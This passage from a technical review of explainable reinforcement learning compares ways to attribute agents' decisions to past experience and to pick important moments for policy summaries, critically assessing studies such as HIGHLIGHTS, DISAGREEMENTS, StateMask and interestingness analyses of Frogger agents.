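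The most informative comparison used a random list with the same number of entries, drawn from all the memories the best agent had used in its test run, regardless of weight. In the grids, agents with random lists did only slightly worse than agents with selected ones and still learned much faster than agents with no list. So most of the benefit there came from having any of the best agent's memories, perhaps because their stored values were useful even where their actions weren't. In the mountain car task, with 50 agents in each group, random lists did substantially worse. Selecting by weight evidently matters more when there are too many possible states for a few random memories to cover.

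Part of the gain also came from choosing the best agent as the teacher. In the mountain car task, the best agents with and without a list reached about the same level, so the list made new agents more likely to find a known solution but didn't lead them to a better one. The experiment also tests how useful the list is to a program, which can copy coordinates without understanding them. The researchers looked at the plots themselves and judged that people could follow the lists, but they did not test this on anyone.

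### Similar moments from the record

If an agent has no such memory, a program can still search a record of its behaviour for a moment like the present one. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, calls this the Dataset Similarity Explanation. The user sees a short video of what the agent did after a similar moment, as a guide to what it may do now. Towers applied the method to agents that play the Atari games Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, using a store of 60,000 screens and the action taken at each.

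Comparing screens pixel by pixel would work poorly, because a change in the background can alter more pixels than a missile about to hit the player. The method compares the agent's internal responses instead:

1. It feeds every stored screen, and the one to be explained, through the agent's network and records the activity of a hidden layer, a stage between input and output.
2. It compresses each of these long lists of numbers into a few, using two standard techniques called PCA and t-SNE.
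3. It measures the straight-line distance between the compressed versions and picks the stored screen closest to the present one.
4. It plays the 50 screens that followed, which takes five seconds.
5. It rules out everything within 50 steps of that match and searches again, to provide a second video.

The second video is there because the same position can lead to different outcomes, depending on chance events in the game or random moves by the agent. The method is a sensible way to forecast behavior, since an agent with a fixed policy should act similarly in similar situations. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) later found that people who saw these videos identified the agent's goal 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

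However, the method sets no maximum distance, so it always finds a closest screen, even if nothing in the store is much like the present one. When the agent is in a completely new situation, the user still gets a video that looks as relevant as any other. Showing the distance next to the video would give the user some warning.

The search also ignores the action, so if the agent has just moved left, the closest stored screen may be one where it moved right. *ProtoX* (2022), which describes a method of explaining agents through typical examples, points out that states that look alike can receive different actions and states that look different may call for the same one. Comparing the network's activity should reduce this problem but can't rule it out, particularly where a small change in a ball's position switches the best move from left to right.

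A matching video does not show why the agent learned to act as it does. Towers and colleagues describe the videos as coming from the agent's training, but Towers describes the store only as past behaviour. The agents in those three games were already trained when other researchers released them. If the recordings came from these finished agents, they had no effect on the policy, however closely they match.

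Searching the wrong record could produce a misleading explanation of Fear-water, the Frogger agent that never jumps into the river. If someone asks why the frog is standing on the grass and the program searches the 2,000 test episodes, it will find another occasion when the frog stood on the grass, and the video will show it staying there. This correctly forecasts what the frog will do, but the falls from which the frog learned to stay are only in the training record.

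### Experience that changed the policy

The obvious way to test whether an experience influenced a policy is to remove it from the training data, train again and see whether the decision changes. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) builds a method on this idea. Its agents learn *offline*, from a fixed set of traces recorded by other agents, so it is clear what removing a trace means.

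Ideally, the method would find the smallest set of traces whose absence changes the decision. That search is hopeless even for a small task. The grid world in the study had 60 training traces, which can form about a billion billion different sets. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore remove whole groups of similar traces at a time:

1. A network trained on sequences turns each trace into a list of numbers that represents it.
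2. A clustering program sorts the traces into groups and decides for itself how many groups there should be.
3. The program adds up the representations of all the traces to get a summary of the full training data, and does the same for the data with each group left out.
4. For each group, the researchers train a new policy without it, using the same settings and starting weights as for the original.
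5. For the decision in question, they find which new policies choose the action furthest from the original one. If several tie, they pick the group whose removal changed the data summary least.

The user then sees three traces from the chosen group. In the grid world, the method attributed a move to the right partly to a trace through the same square and partly to traces elsewhere on the grid.

This kind of distant influence results from how agents learn. Suppose the robot in the six rooms sometimes starts in the last room before the table. A successful run from there raises the Q-value of the final move, and later runs then raise the Q-values of earlier moves, back to the first door. Because the original run never went near room 0, a search for similar moments would not find it, but removing it and retraining might show its effect.

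The grid-world results are fairly believable. Leaving out one of the ten groups changed the action in only 2% to 14% of states, and the method attributed all the decisions it explained to three groups. Deshmukh and colleagues report that the influential groups contained information about reaching goals and avoiding lava.

The result for Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, is much more doubtful. The researchers cut 717 traces into 30-step pieces and got eight groups. The start value in this table is the agent's own estimate of its total reward from the beginning of the game.

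| Group removed | Start value | Actions that changed | Decisions attributed to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 11% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 90% | 5% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92% | 4% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 3% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 31% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92% | 10% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 26% |

About nine in ten actions changed, whichever group the researchers removed. It seems unlikely that every group was essential to nearly every decision. Training a deep network involves a lot of chance, so two policies trained on the same data may also disagree in most states, especially where several actions are about equally good. The original agent's Q-values suggest that such near-ties were common. On average, its Q-values for the new policies' actions were only 1.6 to 1.9 points below those for its own actions, compared with an estimated 86 points from the start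 of the game.

The attributions are also odd. Removing group 3 reduced the start value from 86 to 3, yet the method attributed only 3% of decisions to it, the lowest share. It attributed 57% of decisions to groups 5 and 7, although the agents trained without them had slightly higher start values than the original. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original policy's start value matches or exceeds the others in all three environments, but the results for these two groups contradict that. The preference for the smallest change in the data probably explains much of the pattern, because removing groups 5 and 7 changed the data summary least.

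Retraining tests the influence of a whole group of traces, but the program then chooses three from that group to show the user, based on how closely they resemble the present situation. Nobody has tested the effect of removing only those three, so they may have had little or no influence on the decision even if the group as a whole did.

### Further tests and later work

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, aimed to reproduce the study and check its main claims. One claim is that training on fewer traces lowers the start value, but groups 5 and 7 in the original Seaquest results are exceptions.

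Deshmukh and colleagues also tested their attributions on ten people familiar with the grid world. When asked which trace best explained a move, participants picked one that the method had attributed 70% of the time. When asked to select every relevant trace, nine selected one of the attributed traces, but another attributed trace was selected no more often than a random one. Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the disagreements as people failing to identify the real influences, which assumes that the attributions are correct. People may well choose a trace because it passes through the right square, in which case their agreement with the method is evidence that the trace resembles the situation, not that it caused the move.

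Some later work attributes decisions to segments of traces instead of whole traces. *TREX* (2026) notes that a decision usually results from a sequence of experiences, which is a reason to attribute it to traces and not to single moments. But a long trace can contain several behaviours, and only one may be relevant. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) therefore divide recorded traces into segments that each show a meaningful behaviour, and attribute actions to these segments. A segment that shows a submarine going up for oxygen is easier to understand than a fixed 30-step piece that starts halfway through the climb. People may also find it hard to say what the traces in a cluster have in common, as *Know your Trajectory* (2025) points out.

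### What retraining can show, and what it costs

A good retraining experiment would show what this training procedure tends to produce without certain data. To separate the effect of the missing data from chance, researchers would need to train several policies on the full data and several without each group. They would also need to train policies without random sets of the same size, because any agent may get worse with less data. With five runs for each condition, the eight Seaquest groups would take 85 training runs (5 on the full data, 40 without a group and 40 without a random set), while the study used nine, including the original.

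Even then, a result of "no change" would be ambiguous. If 20 traces all train the robot to take the left door, removing any one of them makes no difference, although removing all 20 would. Grouping similar traces helps, but two different groups can still train the same behavior, so removing only one of them may change nothing.

The problem gets harder when an agent collects its own data, as the robot and the Frogger agents did. Removing an early episode changes the policy slightly, so the agent makes different moves, and soon every later episode differs too. Retraining would measure the combined effect of all these changes. Deshmukh and colleagues left this case to future work, and *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) proposes a form of data attribution for it, both to explain agents and to make training more efficient.

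Estimating an experience's effect from gradients takes less computation than a training run. The gradients give the direction in which training on the experience would push the network's weights. If that push would make the action in question more likely, the method attributes the action partly to the experience. The estimate is accurate only for small changes to the network at one point in training, so it would miss most of the slow spread of value from the table back to the first door.

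Retraining is most practical when someone already suspects a cause. Comparing Fear-water with the best Frogger agent, which was trained with the ordinary drowning penalty, took only one extra training run and points to the penalty far more directly than a search through thousands of episodes would.

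## How are the most important moments of an agent's behaviour chosen?

Few people have time to watch an agent for hours to learn how it behaves overall. A *policy summary* is a small selection of its behaviour, usually short video clips, that they can watch instead. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) compares it to the videos that sports scouts make of players, except that a policy summary should include failures as well as successes.

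The value of a summary depends on which clips it contains. A self-driving car may spend an hour in slow traffic for every few seconds in which another car swerves into its lane, so nearly all clips picked at random would show the traffic.

### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

HIGHLIGHTS picks clips by *state importance*, a score for how much the choice of action in a state matters to the outcome. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in that state:

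I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The user sets a budget, k, for the number of clips. The program then runs the trained agent and builds the summary as it goes:

1. At each step, it calculates the importance of the current state.
2. If the summary has fewer than k clips, it adds one for this state. If the summary is full, it adds the clip only if the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which it then removes.
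3. It includes the moves just before and after the state, so that viewers can see how the agent got there and what happened next.
4. After adding a clip, it skips a fixed number of states so that clips don't overlap.

In their Pacman experiments, Amir and Amir ran each agent 50 times and kept five clips to show viewers. Each 40-state clip contained the important state, the 29 before it and the 10 after it.

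The skipping rule can give a clip too low a score. Suppose a ghost is closing in on Pacman, successive states have importance scores of 20, 35 and 60, and the lowest-scoring clip in the summary has 15. The program adds a clip for the state with 20 and skips the next 50 states, including the one with 60. The most dangerous moment still appears in the clip, because it comes within ten moves. But the clip's recorded score is only 20, so a less important clip with a score of 25 could later replace it.

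### Three measures of importance

Other researchers have kept the idea of importance but calculated it differently, and the choice of formula can reverse the order of two states. Here are two states with three actions each:

| State | Q-values | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus average | Highest minus second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9.8, −50 | 60 | 20.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 10, 2, 1 | 9 | 5.7 | 8 |

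Suppose an agent has two good options and one disastrous one in state A. In state B, it has only one good option, but the worst mistake would lose it just 9 points. The highest action value minus the lowest is how much the agent would lose by making the worst possible mistake, and this is far larger in A. The highest minus the average is how much it would lose by acting at random, and this is also larger in A. The highest minus the second-highest is how much it would lose by taking the next-best action, which is 8 points in B and almost nothing in A.

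The gap in value between the best two actions helps find states where the agent's exact choice matters, but it misses dangers that either of two actions would avoid. If Pacman can escape a ghost by going either left or right, the gap is close to zero, even if both other moves would be fatal.

Subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest has the opposite weakness, because a disastrous action raises the score even if the agent would never choose it. In the six-room task, every middle room has an exit with a Q-value of −1. For a robot that has learned the task perfectly, this gives the middle rooms an importance of 1.9 or 2, compared with 0.081 for room 0. A summary would therefore show the robot in the middle rooms, walking past exits it never takes. If an agent walks along a cliff path, every step scores highly because the agent could jump off.

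The distortion is likely to be worse in tasks with many actions, since at least one of them will usually be terrible. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score may not make sense in such tasks. The lowest Q-value is also often out of date because, as with the success counts, the agent gets no new evidence about an action it has stopped taking.

### Adding diversity

The most important states may all be alike, so a summary of five clips could show five narrow escapes from ghosts. Amir and Amir's second algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, is designed to prevent this by changing the replacement rule. It finds the clip whose important state is most similar to the current state, and replaces that clip if the current state is more important.

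Suppose a summary has room for three clips. It contains two escapes, which score 60 and 55, and a clip of Pacman eating a power pellet, which scores 9. The agent then makes another escape that scores 58. HIGHLIGHTS would remove the power-pellet clip because it has the lowest score, leaving three escapes. If the new escape is most like the one that scored 55, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would replace that escape with the new one and keep the power-pellet clip.

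This rule doesn't guarantee variety, because even a completely new kind of situation must outscore the clip most similar to it. If a new situation scores 40 and its closest match scores 60, the program rejects it, even though the clip that scores 9 stays. The final selection therefore depends partly on which clips the program added early.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was still a benchmark in 2025, when *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir) compared its clips with summaries written by a language model.

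### Testing the clips on people

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Pacman agents. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

In the first study, 40 people judged every pair of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of the agent's play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60% of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent,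 which seemed to take more risks early on. Participants often took this as a sign that it would soon die.

When the researchers looked at each pair of agents separately, HIGHLIGHTS had a statistically significant advantage over random clips only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weakest agents were hard to tell apart whichever clips people saw, while the weakest and strongest were so different that random clips were enough.

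The second study, with 48 people, included HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The odds of a correct choice were 5.15 times as high with its clips as with random ones, and 3.06 times as high with clips from the basic version. In a direct comparison, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significantly better than the basic version only for the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes, with an odds ratio of 4.2.

That result may depend on a single clip. When participants explained their choice between those two agents, they often mentioned that the weaker one got eaten in its HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary. Participants could see different random clips, but they apparently all saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for each agent. If the program had run another 50 games, it might have picked five clips in which the weaker agent survived. Researchers would need to generate several summaries of each agent to find out how much the choice of clips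 varies.

Participants didn't seem to know when they had a good summary. In the second study, they chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. Viewers also can't tell how common a situation is. If an agent dies in one clip out of five, it may die in most games or have died only once in 50. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

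### Critical states

People may also want to know whether to use a robot and when to take over from it. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing people the robot's *critical states*, in which it is very important to take a certain action. People can then compare these with the states they themselves consider critical. If a self-driving car treats red lights and pedestrians as critical but not cyclists, a passenger knows to be ready to brake for cyclists.

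Huang and colleagues define a critical state in two ways. In the first, a state is critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the average by more than a set threshold. In the second, a state is critical if the *entropy* of the policy's action probabilities is below a threshold. Entropy is low when one action is much more likely than the others and high when all actions are about equally likely.

The entropy definition wouldn't work for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards the agent for acting as randomly as possible while still doing its task. The agent learns to vary its actions where the choice hardly matters and to act consistently where it does.

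The two definitions can disagree. In state A, an agent trained this way might split its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 10 and 9.8, but in state B it would nearly always take the action worth 10. State B is therefore more critical when measured by entropy, while state A is more critical when measured by Q-values. The researchers found the Q-values more reliable because a policy can earn the bonus for randomness without really acting randomly. For example, if the simulator limits how sharply a car can turn, the policy can vary between extreme steering commands that all produce the same turn.

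Researchers tested how people respond to critical states using Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They divided 72 participants into six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand. One set was correct, one was missing a critical state, one contained a wrong action, and two contained states that weren't critical. The sixth group saw no states and was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time. All participants then said whether they would take control in each of six situations.

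People who saw the paddle make a wrong move in a critical state trusted the policy much less than those who saw the correct set. Leaving out a critical state didn't significantly lower trust, even though the omission suggested that the paddle would miss balls coming from above. There was weak evidence that people in that group took control more often. With about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is worrying because a gap in what a robot has learned often shows up as something missing from the summary, which viewers have to notice themselves.

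Nearly half of the people who saw a correct set of moments still took control in a critical situation, although they had watched the policy handle a similar one properly.

In a second study, 60 people judged two trained policies for driving on a simulated motorway. The better policy crashed about once every 700 steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 steps and failed in a few simple situations that the better one could handle. Some participants saw critical states from each policy. To choose these, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each policy, took the most critical 10%, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and picked the most critical state from each group. Other participants saw either a minute of ordinary driving or the policy's actions in random states.

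Only the people who had seen critical states took control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one. But they also took control of both policies less often than the other groups did. Critical states helped them tell the policies apart, but also made them more willing to leave the worse one in charge. They also tended to rate the better policy as more trustworthy, but this difference was not statistically significant.

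### Summaries that let viewers predict the rest

A moment can be important without telling viewers anything new. Most people expect a self-driving car to stop at a red light, so seeing it stop doesn't help them predict what it will do elsewhere. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) chose examples by how well a viewer could use them to reconstruct the rest of the policy.

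Choosing examples that help viewers predict an agent's behaviour requires an assumption about how viewers generalise from what they see. Under *imitation learning*, they expect the agent to do what it did in the most similar example. The program builds the summary by repeatedly adding the example that most reduces wrong predictions about the remaining states. Under *inverse reinforcement learning*, viewers first infer the agent's reward and then predict what it would do to get it. The program therefore picks traces that rule out rewards inconsistent with the agent's policy.

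Simulations showed that the assumption matters. One task used a grid of coloured squares, each colour with its own reward. A program that read a summary designed for its own way of generalising predicted 78% to 100% of the agent's actions on the squares later used to test people. It predicted only 11% to 22% when the summary was designed for the other way.

The researchers then asked 147 people to predict nine actions each, either on the grid or in a simulation of HIV treatment. In the treatment task, the agent looked at six blood measurements and decided which of two drugs to give, if any. When people described how they had made their predictions, 78% gave descriptions that fitted imitation and only one person described inferring a goal. They predicted 45% of actions correctly with the imitation summary and 33% with the other summary, compared with 25% by guessing.

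On the grid, 20 people (27%) described inferring the agent's reward, 11 (15%) described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two summaries (38% and 37%), but people who described inferring a reward were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. This doesn't prove that the strategy caused the difference, since people who understood the task better may have been more likely to think about rewards.

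People also relied on details that didn't matter. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the grid, although the instructions said it used only the colours. A program that models viewers as ideal learners will overestimate how much they can learn from its examples. A summary that suits one viewer also may not suit another who generalises differently.

### Showing where two agents disagree

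People often want a summary because they have to choose between agents. Amitai and Amir (2022) point out in *I Don't Think So* that separate summaries can make unequal agents look alike. Two reasonably skilled agents may rank the same states as most important and take the same action in them. The clips then won't show whether one agent is much worse in other states. If the clips show different situations, viewers can't tell what the other agent would have done in them.

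Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, compares the agents in the same states:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and the program checks at every step what the other would do.
2. When the two choose different actions, the program lets the other agent play on from that state for a few moves and records the result.
3. It returns the other agent to the leader's path and continues to the next disagreement.
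4. It repeats the process with the roles reversed, because each agent leads the game into different situations.

The program then ranks the disagreements by comparing the states that the agents reach after several moves. Comparing only the first moves would be misleading, because two cars can overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The program rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and adds the two agents' values for each final state. The importance of the disagreement is the difference between the two totals. For example, if the agents value the leader's final state at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other agent's at 0.2 and 0.3, the totals are 1.7 and 0.5 and the importance is 1.2.

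This works well when the agents have the same goal but one is more skilled, but it can fail when their goals differ. If each agent values its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2, both states total 1.1 and the importance is zero. The summary could therefore omit a disagreement about goals that a person choosing between a fast car and a cautious one would want to see.

Amitai and Amir tested DISAGREEMENTS on 74 people with three agents that play Frogger. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, one with limited vision averaged 55,000, and one with half as much training averaged 50,000. One condition showed separate clips of each agent, chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that measures importance by the gap in value between the best two actions. The other condition used DISAGREEMENTS, and people in it were significantly more likely to identify the better agent in all three pairs.

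Many participants who saw separate clips misjudged the best agent, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs, which they took for indecision. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the clips were chosen, because DISAGREEMENTS also showed both agents on the same screen, while the other group had to compare two videos. The correct answer for the two weaker agents is also uncertain, since their averages came from only ten games each.

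The results were less clear in a second study, in which 45 people compared driving agents with different goals. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of agents. This was mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent trained to keep its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which made it look like the agent trained to stay there. On a question about the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat worse, though the difference could have been due to chance. The method didn't significantly affect people's confidence or satisfaction in either study.

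### When the agent's Q-values are wrong

HIGHLIGHTS, DISAGREEMENTS and one of the definitions of critical states all rely on the agent's own Q-values, which may be wrong in the situations where people most need a warning. If an agent can't see a fast car until it is too late, its Q-values for waiting and crossing will be about the same, so the state before the accident gets low importance. An agent that recognises the danger gives the same state high importance and will probably handle it well. A summary can therefore show an agent competently handling the dangers it recognises and leave out the ones it doesn't.

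Wrong Q-values can also fill a summary with harmless moments. Fear-water, the Frogger agent with the huge penalty for drowning, gives a very low Q-value to jumping towards the river. If importance is measured as the highest Q-value minus the lowest, nearly every state on the bank would count as important, and the clips would show the frog standing on the grass.

Showing the moments an agent considers critical is useful if the viewer wants to know what it has learned to avoid. Huang and colleagues took this approach because a strange choice of moments can reveal a robot's misunderstanding. But a viewer who wants to know which moments really affect the outcome needs accurate Q-values. Amir and Amir found that people significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips only for the best-trained agent. They suggest that the weaker agents' Q-values may have been too inaccurate to pick good clips,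 although the best agent also had more skills to show.

Q-values are hard to compare between agents because they may come from different rewards and so be on different scales. Rescaling each agent's Q-values from 0 to 1 helps, but it is sensitive to extreme values. If an agent has one Q-value of −10,000 and all the others lie between 0 and 5,000, the others end up between 0.67 and 1. Amir and Amir propose averaging importance across several agents, which would help if the agents make different mistakes, but not if they all trained in the same way and make the same ones.

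### Learning importance from outcomes

Researchers can also estimate importance from what happened in the agent's episodes. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained a separate model to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions, without needing the agent's Q-values or access to its network.

EDGE first turns every step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, then captures how steps relate, both within an episode and across similar episodes, and produces one number for each step. EDGE predicts the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers, and the size of a step's weight shows its importance. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 40 has the same weight whether or not the agent is in danger. To explain a particular episode, the researchers also look for steps that correlate strongly with the heavily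 weighted ones.

A step can predict the result without affecting it. In Pong, once the ball has passed the paddle, the agent will lose the point whatever it does. A model that predicts the score could give this moment a high weight, although the mistake came earlier. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) also predicts rewards, but from video alone, and then covers parts of the input to find the states that the prediction depends on. These states, too, may not be the ones that decided the game.

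Researchers can check whether a step matters by changing the agent's action there and observing the result. Guo and colleagues used EDGE's explanations to guide attacks that make agents fail and to correct errors in their policies. The agent's actions at the chosen steps probably matter if an attack there does more damage than one at other steps.

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) finds important moments by training a second network, the mask, to choose at every step whether the agent takes its own action or a random one. The mask is trained to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the expected total reward the same. Without the requirement to replace actions, it could keep the reward unchanged by replacing none. Steps where the mask is likely to keep the agent's own action count as important. In Pong, the mask can randomise the paddle's movements while the ball is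 travelling away, but not when the ball is about to arrive.

Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten tasks, including Pong, the strategy game StarCraft II and the board game Connect 4. They report that it identified the steps that matter to the reward significantly more accurately than earlier methods did. But any test that randomises actions at the chosen steps will tend to favour StateMask, because its training does almost the same thing. Cheng and colleagues also argue that EDGE struggles with long episodes and that an agent's value estimates don't always reflect how much a state affects the final reward.

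The mask's training compares only total rewards, so opposite effects can cancel out. If replacing a bad move gains 5 points and replacing a good one loses 5, the total stays the same and both moves can look unimportant. Redundancy also causes problems. If an agent has two chances to pick up a key and needs only one, the mask can randomise the agent's actions at either chance but not both, so which one counts as important may be arbitrary.

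Later methods have mainly made the mask faster to train or put it to new uses. *RICE* (2024) reports similar accuracy to StateMask with much faster training. It also uses the important steps to improve trained agents, with bigger gains than StateMask's own method. This is indirect evidence that the steps matter, although some of the gain may come from the extra training procedure. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the approach to groups of agents, which share information about the states where the mask has replaced their actions.

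Measuring outcomes avoids the problem of wrong Q-values, but not that of disastrous actions the agent never chooses. Suppose the Q-values for states A and B are correct and the agent takes the best action in each. In A, a random different action is worth 9.8 or −50, or −20.1 on average, so replacing the agent's choice loses an average of 30.1 points. In B, it loses an average of only 8.5. StateMask would therefore tend to treat A as more important, even if the only mistake the agent ever made there was to take the action worth 9.8.

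## Which situations count as interesting when importance is not enough?

Clips chosen for importance tend to show a trained agent at its best, but anyone deciding where to use an agent or what to fix also needs to see the situations it handles badly. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) proposed searching an agent's record for several kinds of situation. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) developed the idea, describing four analyses in detail and trying them on agents that play Frogger.

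Each kind of situation is called an *interestingness element*. It might be a state the agent has rarely visited, or one in which its actions vary a lot. The name comes from data mining, where measures of "interestingness" help find the few patterns in a database that are worth a person's attention.

### Counting what happened

The method needs little that the agent doesn't already have. An agent that learns its Q-values in a table can supply those and the state values. The program only has to add counters for how often the agent was in each state, how often it took each action there, and how often each next state followed. Dividing one count by another gives the estimated chance that action a in state s leads to state s′:

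P(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

If a frog jumps towards a log 200 times and lands in the river 10 times, the estimated chance of drowning is 5%. The game always moves the frog exactly as commanded, so the uncertainty comes from things the frog can't perceive, such as the speed of the log. Because logs speed up at every new level, the 5% is an average over easy and hard levels, and the risk at an advanced level could be much higher.

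In each of four directions, a frog in the study detects only a car, a log, water, a lilypad, the edge of the screen or nothing, and the program treats each combination as a state. "Nothing" can mean empty road or grass, so two moments that look quite different to a viewer can count as the same state.

This table gives the number of states that met the criteria for each element. Optimized is the best player of the three agents, High-vision sees cars from further away, and Fear-water receives a huge penalty for drowning.

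| Element | Criterion | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states met | – | 348 | 390 | 194 |
| Frequent | At least 15,000 visits | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| Infrequent | At most 150 visits | 8 | 20 | 35 |
| Certain | Evenness of 0.1 or less | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| Uncertain | Evenness of 0.85 or more | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Value maximum | No next state has a higher value | 7 | 2 | 3 |
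| Value minimum | No next state has a lower value | 4 | 3 | 2 |

### Rare and common situations

The frequency analysis ranks states by how often the agent visited them. The user can set thresholds, as in the table, or take the few most and least visited states. Frequent states may be where the agent is doing well or where it is stuck. The Fear-water agent's frequent states were on the road and on the grass by the river, while the Optimized agent's also included states on the logs.

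Rare states are harder to interpret. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, a state may be rare because it is hard to reach, like a remote corner of a maze, or because it was so harmful that the agent learned to avoid it. Rarity may also mean that the environment changes a lot. The agent may need more training in an unexplored state, but not in a corner of the maze that leads nowhere.

The Frogger agents show how little the count alone reveals. High-vision rarely stood on a log near the left edge of the screen, but only because it crossed the road on the right and boarded its logs there. It crossed on the right because most cars enter from the left, and a frog near that edge can't see them coming. Fear-water had 35 infrequent states, partly because it quickly learned to avoid logs altogether. This was a serious failure, since the logs are the only way to the lilypads.

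The time of the last visit helps to separate these cases. An "ancient situation", another element in the study, is a state that the agent last visited in the first 40% of its record. Fear-water had 16 of these, High-vision 6 and Optimized 2. If a state is rare and ancient, the agent has probably given it up or stopped passing that way. If it is rare but still comes up now and then, its rarity is more likely due to chance. Neither the number of visits nor the time of the last one can show whether the agent was right to give the state up.

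### Certain and uncertain actions

The second analysis measures how evenly the agent has spread its choices over the available actions. It uses entropy, as one of the definitions of critical states does, but divides by the highest entropy possible so that the result always lies between 0 and 1:

E(s) = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a) / ln N

Here p(a) is the share of visits to the state in which the agent took action a, and N is the number of actions. The sum leaves out actions the agent never took there. An agent that always takes the same action in the state scores 0, and one that takes every action equally often scores 1.

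The frog has four actions. If it has visited a state 100 times and taken these actions 97, 1, 1 and 1 times, the first action contributes 0.030 to the sum and each of the others 0.046. Dividing the total, 0.168, by ln 4 (1.386) gives an evenness of about 0.12. Counts of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give about 0.92.

Under the study's thresholds, the second of these states counts as uncertain, but the first just misses counting as certain, although the frog took the same action 97% of the time. A frog that splits its choices equally between two actions scores only 0.5, and one that splits them equally among three scores 0.79. A state can reach the upper threshold of 0.85 only if the frog has used all four actions there, so the analysis would never report a state as uncertain if the frog only alternated between jumping and going back.

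The score can also hide a strong preference. A frog on the riverbank that never jumps but divides its moves equally among the other three directions scores 0.79, even though it has ruled out the one move that could win the game.

A low score, which marks a state as certain, shows only that the agent acts consistently there, although Sequeira and Gervasio read it as a sign that the agent has learned that part of the task well. The robot that fails whenever it meets a closed door would score 0 if it walked into the door every time. Optimized was certain in most of the river states that involved jumping onto logs, yet 2,395 of its 3,460 deaths in the test episodes were in the river. High scores are ambiguous too, since an agent may vary its actions because several are equally good.

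The score also depends on when the agent made its choices, since the Frogger record includes the training episodes. For example, a frog might visit a state 1,000 times, trying all four actions equally often on the first 400 visits and always taking the best one on the other 600. The final policy always takes the best action in that state, but the evenness over the full record is 0.68.

In the test episodes, the frogs nearly always took the action with the highest Q-value. If the Q-values had stopped changing by then, almost all the variation behind the "uncertain" states must have come from training. The clips come only from the test episodes, partly to show viewers how the agent has learned to handle situations that were once uncertain. A clip of an uncertain state may therefore show a frog that no longer varies its action. Fear-water was very uncertain on the logs but never got onto one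 in the test episodes, so many of its uncertain moments can't appear in any clip.

### Highs and lows in value

The third analysis looks for states that the agent values more, or less, than anything that can come next. A state is a *local maximum* if its value is at least as high as that of every state that has ever followed it, and a *local minimum* if its value is at least as low:

Maximum: V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every observed next state s′

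Minimum: V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every observed next state s′

In the six-room task, room 0 has a value of 0.81 for a perfect learner, and both rooms it leads to have a value of 0.9, so room 0 is a local minimum. The last room before the table has a value of 1. From there, the robot can stay, reach the table or fall through an exit. The table and the exit both have a value of 0 because the value V counts only the reward still to come, and nothing more can happen after either. The last room, not the table, is therefore a local maximum.

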